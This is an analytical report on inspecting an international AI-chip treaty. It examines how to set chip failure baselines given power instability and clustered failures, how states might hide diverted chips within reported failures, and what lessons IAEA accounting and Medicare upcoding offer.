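Even where the grid is reliable, AI training can make a data center's power unsteady by damaging the equipment that supplies it. Thousands of GPUs start and stop computing together, so the data center's demand for power can rise or fall sharply within seconds. *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers* (Malik, 2026) reports that these swings are making batteries, generators and cooling systems malfunction or wear out far sooner than expected.

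allAfrica's *Zimbabwe* (2026), a shorter version of the same story, gives examples from interviews with more than three dozen power experts in the United States and Europe. Cranks in gas engines have broken off, and gas turbines developed cracks at Colossus, the company xAI's data center in Memphis. Some batteries that operators installed to smooth the swings needed replacing within months or even weeks.

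The danger to the chips themselves is less well documented. In *AI数据中心用电新难题*, a Chinese article on the same reporting, 董 cites a warning from the head of the safety-testing company UL Solutions that cracked or worn equipment can cause an electric arc that destroys AI chips. The article reports damage to power equipment in the Middle East, Africa, Europe and the United States, but gives no count of chips lost to arcs. The Summit study linked power swings to memory errors in the GPUs, which is some indirect evidence of a further risk.

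allAfrica quotes an unnamed person involved in data center financing as saying that some sites are available only about 80% of the time. Such a site would be down 73 days a year, about ten times the downtime allowed for the test ban treaty's stations under its 98% requirement. With 100,000 chips, an average of 20,000 would be silent at any moment. One anonymous remark is a poor basis for a baseline, but it suggests that an inspector who assumes nearly continuous service could badly misjudge an honest operator in a rich country.

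Shortages make this worse. Donnellan and colleagues say that long waits for generators, transformers and UPS systems have led some owners to buy second-hand equipment or use unproven suppliers, and that people in the industry believe this has contributed to several failures. An operator that also has to wait months for replacement chips would take much longer to recover from the same accident.

### Comparing national grids

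The standard measure of a grid's reliability is the average time each customer spends without power in a year. It is a poor guide to data centers. It mostly reflects faults on the local lines that serve homes, while a large data center usually connects at high voltage, and it normally leaves out interruptions that last less than a few minutes. Total time without power also matters less than the number of interruptions, since each one is another chance for the backup to fail:

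site outages per year = grid interruptions per year × chance that the backup fails

Suppose one state's grid interrupts a data center twice a year and another's interrupts one 200 times a year. If each site's backup fails once in 100 attempts, the first site loses power once in 50 years and the second twice a year. But if the first site's backup fails once in 10 attempts and the second's once in 1,000, each site loses power once in five years. A baseline that used only the grid's record would give the second operator a large allowance it didn't need.

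Countries that host data centers have very different kinds of grid trouble. South Africa had scheduled rolling blackouts on most days of 2023, so an operator there got regular practice at switching to its own power, which also wore down its batteries. Spain and Portugal have much steadier grids, but nearly all of their mainland territory lost power on April 28, 2025.

In the United States the main concern is that data centers are straining the grid. allAfrica reports that the North American Electric Reliability Corp, which oversees grid reliability, examined data centers using more than 33 gigawatts and judged about three-quarters of the models of their demand insufficient. *Heatwaves intensify data centre crisis* (Alexander, 2026) reports that PJM, the grid operator for a large part of the eastern United States, asked data centers and other large customers to use their own power during two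 heatwaves in July 2026 to help avoid blackouts. The British government has consulted on building similar flexibility into data centers' grid connections.

An inspector would do better to count the interruptions at each site's own grid connection and test how well its backup responds, because these cases don't establish a ranking of states.

### Why failures come in clusters

Chips that share a hall also share its air, cooling plant and electrical circuits. One fault can therefore affect thousands of them, so the standard deviation is no longer the square root of the expected number of failures. If damaging events occur at random and each destroys about the same number of chips, the variance of the annual count is

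variance = ordinary failures per year + events per year × (chips lost per event)²

Suppose an operator of 100,000 chips averages 2,000 ordinary failures and two power or cooling accidents a year, and each accident destroys 200 chips. It should expect 2,400 failures a year. An inspector who assumed that chips fail independently would calculate a standard deviation of 49 and raise an alarm at three standard deviations above the average, or about 2,550 failures. The true standard deviation is √(2,000 + 2 × 200²), or 286, because each accident destroys many chips at once. An honest operator would exceed the limit in about three years out of ten, whenever it had one or two more accidents than usual, while the inspector would expect this only once in about 700 years.

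Raising the limit to three true standard deviations would prevent most of these false accusations, but a state could then remove about 860 chips in an average year without triggering an alarm. If the inspector can confirm each accident and examine the 200 dead chips, it can exclude those chips from the count and test only the ordinary failures. The number a state could remove without triggering an alarm then falls to about 134. Evidence about accidents is therefore more useful to an inspector than a better estimate of the average failure rate.

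Slower causes also produce clusters of failures. Disk failures at the humid Microsoft site rose fourfold, and the rise lasted all summer. If the site normally lost 100 disks a month and failures were independent, that rise would be 30 standard deviations above the average. Errors on individual chips cluster too. On Summit, 33 GPUs had more than one double-bit error, and the median time between errors on the same GPU was 20 hours. Oles and colleagues counted errors on one GPU as separate events only if they were at least five days apart, and an inspector could adopt the same rule for temporary faults.

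### Records an inspector could check

Clusters of failures caused by a blackout or heatwave are hard to handle statistically, but they are easier to confirm than scattered failures because these events also affect people outside the data center.

| Operator's explanation | Outside record | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Blackout or voltage dip | Utility fault logs and meters, outages at nearby sites | Whether the backup worked |
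| Request to leave the grid | Notices and data from the grid operator | Whether the chips ran on generators |
| Heat or humidity | Weather stations | Conditions inside the hall |
| Worn batteries or generators | Suppliers' service and delivery records | Whether any chips were damaged |
| Cut communications cable | The network provider's reports, other customers | What the chips were computing |

The timing of attestation gaps helps an inspector check an operator's claim that a power failure caused them. In a power failure, all the chips on a circuit should stop within moments of one another and of the fault recorded in the utility's log. A blackout doesn't explain why a few hundred chips scattered across the hall stopped attesting two hours before it.

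A drop in a data center's grid meter readings doesn't prove that its chips lost power. When PJM asked data centers to leave the grid in July 2026, their draw from it would have fallen sharply, but many kept running on diesel generators. Alexander describes residents seeing black smoke from the generators. PJM published data on the first of these episodes, so an inspector could confirm that request, but would need fuel delivery records or generator logs to find out whether the chips had power and so should have kept attesting.

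A cut cable is the most awkward case, because the chips may keep running while messages can't get out. Donnellan and colleagues found that damage to fiber and cables was the leading cause of publicly reported outages in 2025, at more than twice its long-term average. It would help to store messages and send them later, as the test ban treaty's stations do.

Some records come from the government under inspection, and a state that owns its utility could invent a blackout, so an inspector should prefer evidence that is hard to fake. A disturbance large enough to change the grid's frequency can be measured at any socket on that grid, including one in a foreign embassy, and satellites can detect a city going dark at night. Neither method would reveal a fault on a single data center's connection, so the inspector could fit its own sealed power meter there and another on the generators. News reports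 are a weaker check, because Donnellan and colleagues rate their accuracy as poor and note that coverage is better in countries with open media. A lack of reports from a closed country would therefore not show that there was no blackout.

Even a confirmed blackout doesn't prove that all the chips are still in the building. Someone could use the outage to remove some, especially if the inspector's cameras lose power along with the servers. The cameras and electronic seals therefore need their own batteries, and after a long outage the inspector should ask to see any chip that has not resumed attesting.

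## Whom each baseline would accuse and what it would let a cheat hide

Suppose two states each have 100,000 monitored chips. State A has new chips and steady power, and an average of 200 chips break each month, or 2.4% a year. State B has older chips and a weak grid, and an average of 600 break each month, or 7.2% a year. An inspector sees only how many chips each state reports as failed, and raises an alarm if a month's total is more than three standard deviations above the failure baseline. For now, assume that chips fail independently, so the standard deviation is the square root of the baseline.

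### One baseline for both states

With a uniform baseline of 400, the average of the two rates, the limit is 400 + 3 × √400 = 460. State B exceeds this limit almost every month, even if it is honest. State A is so far below the limit that it could remove 260 working chips a month and report them as failed. It can reach the limit without crossing it because it learns how many chips broke before it decides how many to take. If 215 break one month, it can take 245.

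The inspector would question B every month, even if B were honest, and would never question A. The alarm would be little use against B either, because it would go off whether B had removed 500 chips or none. To tell whether B's excess was suspicious, the inspector would have to estimate how many chips B would lose if it were honest, which amounts to giving B an adjusted baseline.

A uniform baseline of 600 failures a month has a limit of about 673. An honest B would exceed that limit about once in 50 years, but A could remove 473 chips a month, or nearly 5,700 a year, without exceeding it. That many H100s could reach the training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in about two days.

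| Baseline | Monthly limit | Honest A exceeds it | Honest B exceeds it | Removals A could hide each month | Removals B could hide each month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 400 | 460 | Practically never | Practically every month | 260 | None below the limit |
| Uniform, 600 | 673 | Practically never | About once in 50 years | 473 | 73 |
| Separate, 200 and 600 | 242 and 673 | About once in 50 years | About once in 50 years | 42 | 73 |

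The IAEA's safeguards glossary calls this kind of cheating "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). The operator takes some nuclear material and lets it appear in the books as missing, hoping that inspectors will attribute the loss to measurement error. The glossary notes that the chance of catching this is low when the measurement uncertainty is large.

### What separate baselines gain, and how they lose it

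Separate baselines cut the number of chips A could hide by more than 90% compared with a uniform baseline of 600, without making false accusations of B more likely. But A could still hide 42 chips a month. If it started using each month's chips as soon as it took them, it would reach the draft treaty's training limit in about four months.

The inspector can reduce this by also testing running totals, as the IAEA does with cumulative material unaccounted for. Over a year, months with more failures than expected partly offset months with fewer. A should lose 2,400 chips a year, with a standard deviation of 49, so an annual limit would leave room for 147 removals, compared with 509 under twelve monthly limits. For B, an annual limit would cut the number from about 880 to 255.

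It works much less well if the baseline is wrong. Suppose the inspector's estimate of 600 for B could be off by 30% in either direction, so that the true rate is between 420 and 780. If it is 780, an honest B would exceed the limit of 673 practically every month. To protect B, the inspector has to raise the limit to 780 + 3 × √780, or about 864. But if B's true rate is 600, B could remove 264 chips a month, and if it is 420, B could remove 444. That is nearly as many as A could hide under the uniform baseline of 600. An annual limit would only reduce the 264 a month to about 204, because an error in the baseline doesn't average out.

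Clustered failures also reduce the gain. Failures cluster partly because GPUs share heat and power. One failure can also lead to another, so Min and colleagues counted only each GPU's first failure in their later work on Titan.

Hospital data give an idea of how much clustering might matter. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* compared 41 institutions that treat heart patients and estimated that the variance in their results was 4.39 times what chance alone would predict. Several institutions were outliers before the analysts allowed for this extra variation, but afterwards only one was bad enough for an alert. If the variance in monthly chip failures exceeded chance by the same factor, the standard deviations would be about 2.1 times larger, and the number of removals a cheat could hide would grow from 42 to 89 in A and from 73 to 154 in B.

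Chips may be worse than this. In Meta's larger A100 cluster, the highest 30-day failure rate was nearly three times the long-run average. If B had a month like that, it would report about 1,600 failures. A limit high enough to allow that many would let B remove 1,000 chips in an ordinary month and report them as failures.

When an inspector widens the limits, staying within them also becomes weaker evidence of honesty. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*, a study of Dutch intensive care units from 2013 to 2023, finds that death rates may differ systematically between units inside the widened limits. Registries commonly attribute those differences to chance and don't investigate them.

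### What a few physical checks change

Suppose A has a uniform baseline of 600 and exploits it fully, so that 473 of its 673 reported failures are really removals. An inspector who asks to see two of the 673, chosen at random, has a 91% chance of picking at least one missing chip. With separate baselines, A would hide only 42 removals among 242 reported failures, but the inspector would need 12 checks for a 90% chance. A few random checks can therefore make a loose baseline safer than a tight baseline without checks.

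These figures assume that inspectors would notice any missing chip, but A might present a replica or a chip bought as scrap in its place. To detect a substitute, inspectors must both select it and recognize it as defective, and the IAEA's glossary distinguishes the chances of each. If inspectors recognized only half of A's substitutes, they would need about 25 checks instead of 12.

If inspectors counted every broken chip as working until they had seen it, honest B's high failure count would not matter. But B would have to show them three times as many broken chips as A, and would have more chances to lose one.

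### How a state could enlarge its own allowance

So far, we have assumed that the two states' conditions are fixed. Under an adjusted baseline, a state could gain by changing its conditions, lying about them, or manipulating the record that sets its future allowance.

Real neglect is a poor way to cheat. Suppose A stops maintaining its cooling, its failures rise from 200 to 300 a month, and the inspector correctly raises its baseline to 300. The limit is then about 352, but 300 chips actually break, so the room for removals only grows from 42 to 52. A would lose 100 more chips a month in order to remove ten more undetected. At the 2023 price of $40,000 each, the lost chips would cost $4 million a month.

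Neglect lets A hide more if the inspector overestimates the harm neglect does. If the baseline rises to 300 but only 230 chips break, A can remove 122. Most field studies found that heat has a weaker effect than the Arrhenius formula predicts, so an inspector who relied on that formula could easily make this mistake.

A loses no chips by lying about its conditions. If it convinces the inspector that its chips are as old and its grid as weak as B's, its baseline becomes 600 and it can again remove 473 chips a month. The IAEA's glossary warns of similar entries in nuclear accounts, such as discards and transfers to waste, which it calls "MUF tuners". If nobody verifies these entries, an operator can use them to bring the unexplained amount to any figure it likes. An operator could likewise invent a heatwave to explain missing chips.

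A state can also build up its allowance gradually by always reporting failures just up to the limit, if the inspector sets each year's baseline to the average number the state reported the year before.

| Year | A's baseline | Monthly limit | Removals A could hide each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 242 | 42 |
| 2 | 242 | 289 | 89 |
| 3 | 289 | 340 | 140 |
| 4 | 340 | 395 | 195 |
| 5 | 395 | 455 | 255 |

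After five years, A has removed nearly 8,700 chips without setting off an alarm, compared with about 2,500 if its baseline had stayed at 200. Partial pooling would hardly slow this down, because the estimate for a fleet of this size depends almost entirely on the fleet's own data.

A state would be most tempted to over-report failures in the first year, when inspectors have no earlier record to compare with its reports. It could do this without diverting any chips, by reporting working chips as failed, leaving them in a storeroom, and later returning them to service as repaired. Leaving the state's unconfirmed reports out of its baseline would prevent this.

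Monitoring data like those that Sun and colleagues used to predict failures might also help expose invented ones. A state whose reported failures almost never had warning signs would deserve a closer look. The inspector would also need to know exactly when each node left service. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* rejected a large public dataset from an Italian supercomputer because it lacked that information, and without it nobody can tell whether an odd reading preceded a real fault. The operator would supply both records and could falsify them, but a convincing history for thousands of chips would be harder to invent than a total.

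### What American health insurers did

The best evidence on this kind of manipulation comes from Medicare, the US public health insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. More than half of eligible members choose a private plan, and the government pays the plan a fixed amount for each one. The amount is higher for sicker people, based on a risk score that depends partly on diagnoses the plan itself submits. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, gives an example from 2022 in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026). A plan would have received $8,010 a year for an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes, and $11,630 if it had also recorded vascular disease.

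In the traditional program, Medicare mostly pays doctors for each procedure, so they have little financial reason to record every diagnosis. *Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) found that people in private plans had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have had in the traditional program. MedPAC estimates the gap at 14% in 2024 and projects 10% for 2026.

The size of the gap is in dispute. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an estimate of only 1.5% to 2% by leaders of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare. However, MedPAC lists several recent studies that used different methods and got much larger figures, including 17.4% and 18.6% for 2021.

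A high score isn't necessarily dishonest, because some plans keep fuller records of real illness. MedPAC says the causes range from fuller records to fraud, and that the available data often can't separate them.

Independent measurements make exaggeration easier to spot. MedPAC describes a study based on laboratory data and medical records that found obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common in private plans than in the traditional program, though diabetes was more common. Another study found that private plans reported obesity 96% more often and moderate kidney disease 56% more often. Records that inspectors collect themselves, such as readings from their own temperature sensors, could serve the same purpose as the laboratory data.

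In Medicare the reward is money, whereas a larger failure baseline would protect a state from suspicion. Hospitals judged by their death rates have a comparable incentive, because recording patients as sicker raises the number of deaths expected. *Risk-Adjusted Mortality* used one hospital's own records to find which secondary diagnoses were most associated with a higher risk category under two rating systems. It suggests that teaching doctors to document these conditions could help a hospital's reputation as well as its revenue. Such training may only make the records more accurate, but the paper shows that an institution can learn which entries matter without studying the formula. Secrecy would therefore do little to protect a chip inspector's formula from manipulation, and it would make the formula harder for states to trust.

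If both states in the chip example exaggerated their baselines by 14%, the room for removals would rise from 42 to about 73 a month in A, and from 73 to about 162 in B. These figures are only an illustration. States might be more cautious than insurers because the penalty for discovery could be worse, or bolder because they have more to gain.

### Remedies that worked and one that was unfair

Congress requires CMS to correct for exaggeration by cutting every private plan's risk scores by at least 5.9%, and CMS has never cut them by more than that. According to MedPAC, 16% of members in 2024 were in plans whose scores were inflated by less than the cut, which left those plans underpaid. Eight insurers had scores that averaged more than 20% above the traditional program's, and they kept most of their gain.

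A flat cut would be just as unfair to states. Suppose an inspector assumed that every state exaggerated by 14% and scaled all baselines down to match. If B had told the truth, its baseline would still fall from 600 to 526 and its limit to 595, so it would exceed the limit in more than half of all months. *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding* describes proposals to base each plan's correction on its own observed exaggeration instead. To do this for chips, inspectors would have to check a sample of each state's claims.

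CMS has had more success removing the diagnoses that are easiest to manipulate. One of its principles, quoted in McDermott's *CMS Finalizes Risk Adjustment Model in 2024 Rate Announcement*, is to exclude diagnoses prone to "intentional or unintentional discretionary coding variation". Its revised formula dropped angina and one type of malnutrition, and gave the same weight to diabetes with and without complications, so plans no longer gained by recording a more severe form. Geruso had recommended this general approach in UT Austin's *Upcoding Inflates Medicare Costs in Excess of 2 Billion* (2015). MedPAC estimates that in 2024 the gap would have been about 18% under the old formula and 9% under the new one. MedPAC has only one year of data on the new formula, and plans may still learn to exploit it.

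Arnold Ventures' *Comment Letter on 2027 MA Advance Notice* (2026) cites MedPAC's finding that about half of the gap comes from health risk assessments and from chart reviews, in which insurers search old medical records for diagnoses they haven't yet submitted. Under CMS's *CY 2027 Rate Announcement*, chart-review diagnoses that aren't linked to a record of care will no longer count, except for people who switch insurers. A chip inspector could likewise refuse to adjust for a hot spell or power cut that an operator reports only after its failures have exceeded the limit.

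### Which conditions an inspector could adjust for

For each condition, an inspector should ask whether anyone outside the state can verify it and whether the state can choose it.

| Condition | Can an inspector verify it? | Can the state choose it? | Suitable allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip model | Yes, from attestations and the maker's records | Only when it buys chips | A separate rate for each model |
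| Chip age | Yes, from the date of manufacture | Slowly, by delaying replacement | A rate for each age, based on many operators |
| Temperature in the hall | Yes, with the inspector's own sensors | Yes, within the limits of its cooling | None above a standard temperature |
| Power outages | Mostly, with sealed meters | Partly, if it controls the grid or neglects backup power | Exclude chips confirmed dead after a confirmed outage |
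| Parts supply | Partly, from sales records and export rules | Partly, if it buys smuggled chips | A longer repair time, but no extra failures |
| Maintenance and skill | Only roughly | Yes | None |

For catching cheats, verifying that a state runs its chips in bad conditions matters more than knowing whether it chose those conditions. A state that does run them in bad conditions uses up most of the extra allowance on chips that break, while a state that falsely claims to can use the whole extra allowance to hide removals. Whether the state chose the conditions matters more for deciding who should bear the cost of the extra failures.

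Chip model and age are the safest conditions to use in a baseline. Scher and Thiergart suggest that firms document every transfer and storage of components along the chip supply chain, which would give an inspector both facts without relying on the operator. A state would gain little by keeping old chips running to raise its allowance if the inspector counted each model and age group separately.

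Temperature is easy to measure but easy to change. An operator could warm the air around a sensor, or let one hall overheat and claim that the others were just as hot. The inspector could allow for the temperature that ordinary cooling can maintain and leave the operator responsible for anything above it. If hot halls must have an allowance, a single allowance for all of them would be better than one that rises in steps, for the same reason that CMS gave every level of diabetes the same weight.

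An inspector could check a claimed power outage using meters and other sensors separate from the chips. Baker and colleagues describe how such sensors could help check whether a data center has declared all the computing it must have done. That use still has unsolved technical problems, but confirming an outage is simpler because the inspector only needs to know whether power was flowing.

The operator's own description of a fault is a poor basis for any allowance. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* lists 69 GPU incidents at GWDG, a German research computing center, of which 31 are labeled "GPU error / problem" and another five "unknown". More than half of the entries give no useful cause, even though the center was not under inspection. A state that was could blame its failures on whatever cause it preferred by choosing that label.

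Leaving maintenance and skill out of the baseline closes a loophole, but it can put honest operators over the limit. Suppose half of B's 400 extra failures come from old chips and confirmed outages, and the other half from poor maintenance. If the inspector allows only for the first half, B's baseline is 400 and its limit is 460, the same as under the original uniform baseline, so B still exceeds the limit almost every month. The only benefit is at A, where the limit falls to 242.

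B's alarms would do little harm if each led only to the first steps of a graduated response. But Scher and colleagues' draft includes a harsher fallback. If inspectors can't get enough assurance about how chips are being used, the state must switch the chips off, and inspectors must keep verifying that they stay off. An honest state with poor records would have good reason to fear that rule.

### Two meanings of equal treatment

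Treating states equally could mean giving every state the same limit, or giving every honest state the same chance of a false accusation. Negotiators can't have both unless the states have similar failure rates. With a limit of 460 for everyone, an honest A practically never exceeds it and an honest B nearly always does. To give both about the same small chance of a false accusation, the inspector has to set A's limit at 242 and B's at 673.

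Statisticians who compare healthcare providers usually begin with the second meaning, since they often set limits by the chance that a normal provider falls outside them, according to *Detecting and Visualizing Outliers in Provider Profiling Using Funnel Plots*. The IAEA also fixes its false alarm probability before testing, generally at a small value such as 1%. A chip inspectorate that tested 20 states every month at 1% would expect two or three false alarms a year.

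Even setting the limit at three standard deviations for everyone does not give operators equal chances of a false alarm, because failures come in whole numbers. *Specifying the Probability Characteristics of Funnel Plot Control Limits* (Manktelow and Seaton, 2012) examined this problem for hospital death rates. An operator with only 100 chips and A's failure rate would expect one failure every five months. Two failures in the same month would put it over the limit, and that would happen by chance about once in five years, compared with once in 50 years for A. For small fleets, the inspector should therefore choose the probability of a false alarm first and calculate the limit from it.

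Separate baselines also give B more room to cheat than A, even though both face the same chance of false accusation. B can hide 73 removals a month and A only 42, because the number of failures varies more by chance when more chips fail. A could reasonably complain about this. If the inspector lowered B's limit to 642, so that B could also hide only 42, an honest B would exceed it about once every two years instead of once every 50. The states would have to decide in advance whether B should accept the extra false alarms or A should accept that B can hide more chips.
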